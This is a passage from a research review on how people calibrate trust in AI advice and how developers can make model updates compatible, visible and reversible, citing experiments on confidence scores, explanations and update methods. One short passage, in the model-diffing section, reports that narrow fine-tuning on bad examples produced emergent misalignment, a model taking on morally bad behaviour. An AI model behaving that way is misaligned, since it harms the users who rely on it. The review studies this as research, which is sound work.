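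Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so these results do not show how people feel a week later. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. Even so, a developer who reverses a bad update should not expect users' trust to return as quickly as the old version. In the factory research, operators' trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered over time, though not always completely. With a permanent fault, it kept falling until they understood the fault and learned to work around it.

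### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. This was because people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

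Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people making estimates and forecasts gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

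The two findings are compatible because people mostly show appreciation before they have seen the algorithm fail and aversion afterwards. Research on older automation fits this sequence. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. People who expected automation to be perfect could stop using it once they found that it wasn't.

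Algorithm aversion is less clearly a serious mistake when the system can change. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gave up money by rejecting the better forecaster, and Biswas and colleagues describe the aversion as a loss of trust beyond what the updating rule would justify. But that rule assumes a fixed system. A sharp loss of trust would be excessive after one error from an unchanged system, though it may be correct when a familiar product suddenly makes several errors after an update. Users often can't tell which situation they are in.

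### Systems that seem to learn

Whether an old failure should still count also depends on whether the system has learned from it. People readily assume that a human colleague will not repeat a mistake. If they think of software as fixed, they have less reason to forgive its errors, which may partly explain algorithm aversion.

*Watch Me Improve* (Benedikt Berger, Martin Adam and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they had no experience with. After seeing the advisers make errors, people relied less on the algorithm than on the human. Showing people that the algorithm improved with experience offset this effect.

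This is good news for developers of systems that do improve, but people can start relying on a system again because it seems to have learned, even if it hasn't. Wang and Yin's participants, for example, tended to take a change in a model's explanations as a sign that the model had become more accurate.

Newcomers who expect an AI to correct its own errors may also believe that it learns from each correction. Those who do will discount the failure they have just seen and check less carefully next time. For most chat assistants the belief is false, because corrections do not change the model's weights. It is only slightly more accurate for a product that does train on live use, such as Cursor's Tab model, because one programmer's rejected suggestion is a tiny part of the training data.

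After a user corrects a chat assistant, it often gets the same question right for the rest of the conversation. The user can easily conclude that the assistant has learned, but it can make the same mistake again in the next conversation.

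## Whether confidence scores and explanations help people rely on AI correctly

Because learning from experience is slow and an update can undo it, designers have tried to help users with each decision. They can show the system's overall accuracy, a confidence score for the current answer, or an explanation of that answer. They can also make people think about the problem before showing them the output.

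### Measuring appropriate reliance

Simple agreement with the system is a poor test of such aids, because it includes answers that people would have given anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two shares:

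- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they were wrong and the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the advice is wrong.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system each diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly, though not the same 70. The table shows how many of the doctor's final diagnoses match the system's when it gives advice alone and when it adds an explanation.

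| Doctor's first diagnosis and the advice | Patients | Matches, plain advice | Matches, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong, system right | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Doctor right, system wrong | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 78 |

With the explanation, the doctor makes 68 correct diagnoses instead of 76, fewer than either the doctor or the system would have made alone. Relative AI reliance falls from 50% to 40%, and relative self-reliance from 80% to 50%. But agreement rises from 74 to 78, so a developer who tracked only agreement would count the explanation as a success.

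Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. This standard is demanding because people can't meet it when the AI's errors follow no pattern they can detect. Their best policy is then to always follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall, which does no better than that one alone. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may also change how they use it, so the two shares may not describe people who see the advice straight away. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists this method as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether the approaches agree with each other or remain valid across fields.

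### Stated accuracy

The simplest aid is a single accuracy figure for the whole system. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. After each guess, people saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The researchers had trained four models with those accuracies and picked 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so every figure was true.

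People switched to the model's answer more often, and said they trusted it more, when its stated accuracy was higher. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. After that, the stated accuracy still influenced people, but less. In further experiments, the stated accuracy kept its influence when the model got everything right in the first half, and lost nearly all of it when the model got only 55% right.

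It was reasonable for people to keep using the stated figure, because the researchers had measured it on 500 other people and 20 dates are weak evidence by comparison. Pooling 95% of 500 with 80% of 20 gives 94%. But the 500 cases may not resemble the user's own, and after an update, the figure describes the old model.

As in the Marvin game, a single accuracy figure for a whole system can't help people choose between its answers. Making the figure easier to understand does not solve this. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand a system's accuracy without necessarily improving their reliance on it or their results.

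### Confidence in each answer

A confidence score gives people a reason to rely on some answers more than others. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases and then did 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. In each case they made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Half of them also saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked that these scores matched the model's record.

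As intended, showing the confidence scores led people to choose the model's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the scores they chose it about equally often whatever its confidence. However, their final answers were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at where people and the model made mistakes. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it, so there were few answers to correct. When it was unsure, the cases were hard for people too. Participants averaged 65% accuracy on their own and the model averaged 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Someone who knew only the confidence score could therefore have done no better than to follow the model every time. Low confidence is a useful warning if the user has a better source to consult, such as, in medicine,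 another test or a colleague who knows the patient.

A well-calibrated confidence score can also fail to show which answers are right. A model that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025) held the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied the probability that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. Each 0.1 increase in that probability went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the better of the person and the AI. So a developer could help users by improving the confidence scores without changing the model's answers.

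### Explanations and acceptance

Explanations are meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes, since a bad reason should alert them to a bad answer. In early studies, people with explained advice did better than people without AI, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them spot bad answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better still in these studies. In a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the AI scored 74.6%, and the AI alone scored 87.0%. When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will raise their score, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad.

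Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their study, 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI always showed its confidence, and in some versions it also highlighted the words behind its answer or, for the logic questions, gave a short written argument.

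People who saw the AI's confidence scores but no explanations were more accurate than both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Adding an explanation made no reliable difference on any task, and the beer review score was 88%. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

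With the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

Explanations written by a person were no more effective than machine-generated ones, though more people rated the AI's help as useful when they had a person's explanations. Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to accept the AI's doubtful answers, but they then had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve.

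Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable result in a study of 199 people using another set of hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points among people who saw explanations and lowered it by 1.6 points among those who didn't. However, the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews by design, and even the people with explanations reached only 56% accuracy.

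The type of explanation also affects how people rely on AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to right advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only showed which features mattered. But examples also made people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. Whether examples help overall depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

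### Models that people can see through

A developer can build a model simple enough to understand instead of explaining a complicated one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either how much each feature added to the predicted price or only the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

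People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, an ability called simulatability. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by copying them.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this calculation corrected the estimate less than people who saw only the result. A user who has learned to predict a system's answers may therefore still not know when those answers are wrong.

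Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When a note in their fourth experiment pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the transparent model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. People shown a transparent model also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where they had estimated every price before seeing any model. This fits the distraction explanation, because they had already looked at the apartments themselves.

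### Making people think first

If people accept wrong advice because they don't think about it, an interface can make them think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways to do this, called cognitive forcing. People had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Their task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

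The table compares the 199 participants' success at finding the ingredient without AI, with a suggestion and explanation shown at once, and with forcing.

| | No AI | Shown at once | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those pictures than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the pictures, this implies that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing made people more sceptical of all the advice, whether right or wrong. It would be more worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with Marvin.

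People also handled wrong advice best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its design by user satisfaction would tend to drop forcing. Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, but their evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly helped only those people choose both the right ingredient and the right replacement, but it helped them and people who enjoy hard thinking less by similar amounts in finding the right ingredient.

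### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often skip it and accept the answer. On this view, earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the ones they used did not make checking much easier.

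Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without the line. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had the line. Checking whether the line crosses a wall is quicker than solving a maze of that size.

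The other studies varied how much effort checking took and how much a right answer paid. A written list of turns was harder to check than a line because people had to trace the turns through the maze themselves. Overreliance fell further when checking took less effort, and it also fell when a right answer paid more. So people don't inevitably accept whatever an AI suggests, although some accounts of overreliance imply that they do.

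Every wrong answer in the maze task came with a visible flaw, which isn't true of most real tasks. For example, highlighted words in a review can accurately show the AI's reasons even when its answer is wrong. A language model's written argument may be even less helpful if training has made its errors harder to spot. The closest real equivalent to the line in the maze is an explanation that people can check independently, such as a page reference to the sentence that supports a claim.

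### Predicting a language model's other answers

An explanation might also help people predict a system's behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, a person might see GPT-4's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. In the second phase, people also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

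Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth consider the accuracy gain a modest improvement, but with 700 predictions in each phase, it amounts to 14 more correct answers and could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much harder to attribute to chance.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also settled the second question. They helped little when the second question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some people who would otherwise have predicted correctly changed their minds because of a plausible detail that did not affect the model's next answer.

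Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, and explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. A developer who tested explanations only on language models would greatly overestimate how much they help people.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better, but other recent experiments show a similar pattern:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, though they felt more confident.
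- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them recognise errors.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI made more use of its explanations, while those who went to the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at the evidence.

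### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its task, so it helps to look at many experiments together. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on AI that predates chat assistants. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

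*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining people and AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

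The same team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a review that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, so the loss reappears in the newer evidence.

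That second figure rests on only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between studies. Choosing the winner after seeing the scores slightly overstates its performance, since the higher of two noisy scores is partly luck. The AI agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because only 30 papers were checked at each stage.

Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues, because explanations that make people accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, would produce the same pattern whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Results were also better on both comparisons in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. These are correlations between studies that differ in many ways,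 and Vaccaro and colleagues present them as ideas to test in experiments.

An update can change whether the person or the AI performs better. If a doctor is better than the old version of a diagnostic system but worse than the new one, the same habit of checking and overriding the system may go from helping to hindering, even if the screen looks the same.

### Confidence and explanations after an update

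Most of these experiments used an AI that stayed the same. In a product that changes, confidence scores and explanations can go out of date.

The raw probabilities that a network computes often don't match how often it is right. Bansal and colleagues had this problem with the network in their review tasks, and corrected it by fitting a curve from raw scores to actual accuracy on a separate set of examples. A curve fitted to one version may be wrong for the next. Suppose the old version was right 80% of the time when its raw score was 0.9, so the screen shows 80%. The new version is right only 65% of the time at the same raw score, but the developer keeps the old curve, so the screen still shows 80%. With Marvin's payoffs, a player who accepts these answers expects to break even but loses an average of 3 cents on each.

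Recalibrating requires answers that someone has checked. A developer needs about 250 of them at each level of confidence to measure an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 points either way. Where feedback is slow, as in a hospital, the next version may be out before the developer has enough. Recalibration also can't repair a score that has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it adjusts the scores without ever moving a less confident answer above a more confident one.

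If the developer keeps confidence scores accurate, a user who uses them to decide case by case whether to rely on the AI has less to relearn after an update than one who has memorised where the old version failed.

Explanations have a more lasting effect, because people learn from them. *Expl(AI)ned* (2023) describes two experiments, one with lay people playing an investment game and one with property professionals pricing German apartments. Explanations of which features mattered changed how people weighed the information themselves, and the changes carried over to related tasks. People also held on to misconceptions, because they gave more weight to explanations that fitted what they already believed.

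Neither experiment updated the AI, but an update could mislead people who had learned how the model priced New York apartments. Someone who has studied the transparent model knows that it adds $350,000 for each bathroom. If the developer retrains it and the figure drops to $250,000 while everything else stays the same, that person will overestimate the model's price for a three-bathroom apartment by $300,000. An updated explanation would show the new figure, but the person might no longer be reading the explanations.

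## Ways to make updates compatible, visible and reversible

Ordinary training gives a new model no particular reason to keep the old one's right answers. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding such a reason to the training loss:

total loss = Σ ℓᵢ + λ Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the new model's ordinary loss on training example i, rᵢ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compatibility matters. An example the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times, and every other example counts once.

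Suppose a change to the weights would correct five old errors and introduce three new ones. If every error adds the same amount to the loss, the change lowers the ordinary training loss. With λ = 1, the three new errors count as six, so the change would raise the loss. A large λ therefore reduces accuracy, and in the extreme case the new model is a copy of the old one.

According to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), written by members of the same team, compatibility on data from three high-stakes fields rose at first with little loss of performance. Performance fell substantially only at higher values of λ.

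The best value of λ depends on how long people keep each version. In the Marvin game, a new error costs an experienced player 20 cents until the player notices it, because a gain of 4 cents becomes a loss of 16. After that it costs 4 cents, because the player presses the button instead. Correcting an old error gains the player nothing until the player notices the correction, and 4 cents after that. If the player relearns after k of the N rounds between updates, the value of λ that balances these losses and gains is 5k/(N − k), which is about 0.6 if relearning takes a tenth of the time between updates and 5 if it takes half.

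### Copying the old model's scores

Retraining a model can cause new errors even when overall accuracy stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images, one was right and the other wrong. Replacing either with the other would therefore create new errors on about 5% of images without improving overall accuracy.

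Yan and colleagues tested a penalty of the same form as Bansal's, along with a method of their own called focal distillation. Distillation trains the new network to reproduce the old network's scores for all the possible answers. Focal distillation does this with extra force where the old network was right, by adding to the ordinary loss

(α + βr) × ½‖s_new − s_old‖²,

where s_new and s_old are the two networks' lists of scores. With α = 1 and β = 5, the old scores count six times as much on examples that the old network got right. Copying only those examples worked much less well. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can avoid new errors.

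The table shows new errors as a share of all test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The new model's total error rate is in brackets.

| Update | Ordinary training | Simple penalty | Focal distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | 6.44% (30.29%) | 5.72% (29.34%) | 2.35% (30.47%) |
| Larger network | 4.89% (25.85%) | 3.78% (24.41%) | 2.92% (26.53%) |
| Twice as many categories | 8.05% (23.65%) | 7.70% (23.74%) | 7.37% (25.11%) |

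In the first row, focal distillation raises the compatibility score from 0.91 to 0.97, but the update in that row brought no improvement that could be lost. With a larger network, focal distillation gave up some of the improvement, while the simple penalty prevented fewer new errors but made the model more accurate. The penalty does not reliably prevent new errors, however. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised them from 7.77% to 11.07%.

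Neither method helped much when the new model had to learn more categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to shrinking margins. A classifier chooses the category with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between the right category's score and the next highest. Adding categories narrows this gap for the old ones, so a smaller shift in the scores can change an answer.

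Ricci and colleagues add a constant to the new categories' scores during training. Suppose the constant is 1.5, an old category scores 4 and a new one scores 3. The constant raises the new category's score to 4.5, above the old one's, so training keeps pushing the old category's score up. The developer removes the constant before release, which leaves the old categories with wider margins. To protect performance on the new categories, Ricci and colleagues also distil from both the old model and a separately trained new one.

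In a test that doubled ImageNet's categories from 500 to 1,000, the new method reduced new errors on the old categories from 9.15% to 6.09%, while total error stayed about the same (32.88% and 32.76%). The new model still got about 8% of the old model's right answers wrong. The simple penalty, at 7.24%, beat both versions of focal distillation in this test, so the ranking in the table does not hold everywhere. The new method also requires the developer to train another full model and find a suitable constant for each dataset.

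### Compatible language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models that companies fit to a task with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When a developer replaces the underlying model, the company has to retrain its adapter, and the retrained model makes new errors. MUSCLE trains the adapter further, token by token, moving its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version when it already predicts the right token and towards those of the old version when it doesn't.

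For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut new errors on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, from 10.27% of questions to 6.10%, a reduction of 41%. But accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so errors of all kinds fell by 24%. Much of the improvement in compatibility may therefore have come from the model getting better overall.

MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. When an update to Microsoft's small Phi model was already a clear improvement, MUSCLE slightly increased new errors on HellaSwag, from 3.09% to 3.33%. Copying the oldest Phi model, which was right only 3.4% of the time in mathematics, lowered the new model's accuracy in that subject by 3 points. Echterhoff and colleagues left out updates that change the model's token vocabulary, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

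They argue that developers should also count some changes from one wrong answer to another. A doctor may have learned that a system often mistakes one rash for another, and may correct for it automatically. If the new version mistakes the first rash for a third, the doctor's correction no longer works, even though both versions are wrong.

All these methods need correct answers to train on, which may not exist for sepsis. Hatherley notes that compatibility can also work against the purpose of an update. If a hospital retrains its system because its patients have changed, keeping the new version compatible with the old one may limit how well it adapts. Echterhoff and colleagues add that the new model could inherit the old one's biases.

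### Showing people where two versions differ

If an update changes a system's behaviour, its developer can at least show people the change. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested which examples to show. They recruited 308 people online and kept 280 after excluding those who failed an attention check or gave the system no relevant corrections.

The participants trained an agent that moved around a grid. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The system then proposed a replacement from a set of agents trained in advance, choosing the one that best matched the corrections so far.

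One group learned only that the agent had been updated, and the update took effect automatically. The others watched the old and new agents play side by side and decided whether to accept the new one. Solomon and colleagues had told them that an update could make the agent worse. What differed was the board on which they saw the two agents:

- 62 people saw the board on which they had just corrected the agent;
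- 76 saw a board chosen at random;
- 73 saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

An update counted as harmful if the new agent did worse on average across 18 boards. People who saw the board with the largest difference judged harmful updates correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. For helpful updates, seeing the largest-difference board gave only a minor advantage.

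The corrected board was better for the narrower purpose of showing that an update had improved play on that particular board. People who saw it recognised such improvements 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference. But people who saw the corrected board may have mistaken an improvement on one board for a general improvement. In everyday use, people often test an update in the same way, by retrying a question that the old version got wrong.

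People's satisfaction did not reflect how well they judged. They rated the demonstrations 4.98 on average for the corrected board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board, and these differences could have been due to chance. A developer who chose between the displays by these ratings would have had no reason to pick the better one. However, people who saw the corrected board were more likely to say that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

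The choice of board also affected which agent people ended up with. Final agents scored an average of 9.77 in the largest-difference group, 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the group that received updates automatically. At the end, participants could play a round for money themselves or let the agent play. In the largest-difference group only, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't.

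Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they knew the scoring rule and had a small space to search. The developer of a chat assistant has neither advantage. The developer could still run both versions on a large collection of real requests and show users the answers that differ most, but users would have to judge which answer was better. Showing only the most extreme example can also mislead users, since an update that helps in most cases may do badly in that one. The participants in the study were not experts, and it is unclear whether doctors would benefit as much.

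### Explaining an update

Hatherley suggests bi-factual explanations, which compare two outputs that a system actually gave. Such an explanation would show a doctor why the same findings led to x before an update and y after it. Some existing methods instead describe what would have changed an answer, for example that an applicant with an income of £45,000 would have received the loan.

Researchers have done little to develop explanations of how an update changes a system's reasoning, and Hatherley expects them to share the weaknesses of existing explanations. They would only approximate the change, so they could give a doctor a plausible but wrong cause and make the doctor overconfident. They would also give a busy doctor more to read.

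Hatherley also proposes dynamic model reporting, in which the developer issues an "update card" with each new version. The card would list changes in the system's performance, training data, biases and error boundary, and in whether it tends to diagnose a condition liberally or cautiously. A card could prompt a doctor to check elderly patients again, but it would not show why one patient's diagnosis had changed. This kind of reporting also becomes impractical when updates are frequent. At Composer's fastest pace of release, Cursor would have to issue more than 30 cards a week.

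Because of these limits, Hatherley concludes that hospitals and other high-stakes users may often do best with models simple enough to understand directly. For example, the developer of the apartment-pricing model could describe its update in one sentence by giving the new amount per bathroom. Hatherley accepts that a simpler model may be less accurate, but notes that researchers dispute how often this happens. In the pricing experiments, seeing inside a model did not help people catch its errors, so simpler models would help users understand updates but might not help them check answers.

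### Comparing the insides of two versions

Researchers can also look for changes in a network's activations before and after an update, an approach called model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. It is a separate network that learns a single list of features from both versions. A feature is a pattern of activations that often corresponds to a concept people recognise. A feature that matters in only one version may represent something the update added or removed.

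In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that early results needed correcting because the usual way of training crosscoders wrongly labels some shared features as new. With a better method, they compared a small Gemma model before and after its training as a chat assistant. The new features included ones for false information and for different reasons to refuse a request.

OpenAI researchers used a related comparison that year to study emergent misalignment. They found a feature associated with morally bad characters that became more active after narrow training on bad examples. Steering the model away from this feature reduced the bad behaviour.

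Sometimes an update visibly changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference over the first few tokens of random passages. When they added this average difference to the model's activations, it wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. But the effect largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into that data, as a developer would typically do in a large update.

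Model diffing requires the weights of both versions, so developers and auditors can use it, but customers of a closed model cannot. It can suggest that an update concerned refusals or medicine, but it does not yet show a doctor which patients' diagnoses have become less reliable.

### Keeping the old version

Users who can't see what an update changed may prefer to postpone it. Programmers can often do this by pinning a version, which means requesting a model by an exact, dated name instead of a name that the provider redirects to each new release. Pinning normally keeps the weights the same, but it doesn't protect against faults in the provider's routing or serving software, such as those that affected Claude in 2025.

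ChatGPT's users had no such option when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. OpenAI restored the old model within days, but only for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

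The first withdrawal was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the model and could run it. Keeping old versions available indefinitely is expensive because a provider has to reserve hardware for each one, even if few people use it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that the cost and complexity of serving old models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, which takes only storage. Those weights could help someone investigate an old failure, but customers can't query a model that is no longer being served.

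A pinned version keeps its faults, and it can become less accurate as a hospital's patients change. A customer who skips several releases will eventually have to adapt to all their changes at once. Pinning is most useful for letting customers choose when to relearn a system and test its replacement beforehand.

That testing can take a lot of work when a company has built its own tools around a model. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied stored programs that make a model zoom in on parts of a screenshot before it clicks. Testing one of these programs properly on a new model takes two to four requests per task. A shorter test takes one request and shows the new model the zoomed views that the old model chose.

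They tried this with switches from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. No program detectably went from helping to harming, or the reverse. In three of four settings, keeping the decisions made for the old model worked as well as the best possible choice. These results are reassuring about those two switches, but they don't show whether the cheaper test would catch a program that had become harmful.

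### Staged release and fallback

Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first, but they may still need many checked answers to notice a problem. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no diagnoses, and an update raises its error rate from 10% to 12%. A hospital would need about 3,800 checked diagnoses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

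It can avoid most of that work by running the new version silently alongside the old one on the same patients. If the update introduces errors in 6% of diagnoses and corrects 4%, about 2,000 patients are enough. Doctors have to check only the 200 or so patients on whom the versions disagree, because both versions give the same diagnosis for the rest. But a silent trial can't show how people will respond to the new version, so a staged release is still useful afterwards.

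Staged releases have a drawback for users, too. Two colleagues may be using different versions without knowing it, which makes complaints like those about Claude Code hard to interpret.

A developer can also keep both versions running and send only the riskiest requests to the old one. In the only case where Sheng and Lu found a clear benefit, a signal that compared the two versions caught five of the 17 new errors, while the new model's low confidence caught none. They chose the signals after seeing the results, but a developer would have to choose in advance. Comparing the versions also requires running both on every request, which adds to the cost of keeping the old one.

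### Rules on changes approved in advance

An update can also make a regulator's evidence about a medical device out of date. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement would make frequent retraining impractical.

Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission, provided the manufacturer follows the plan.

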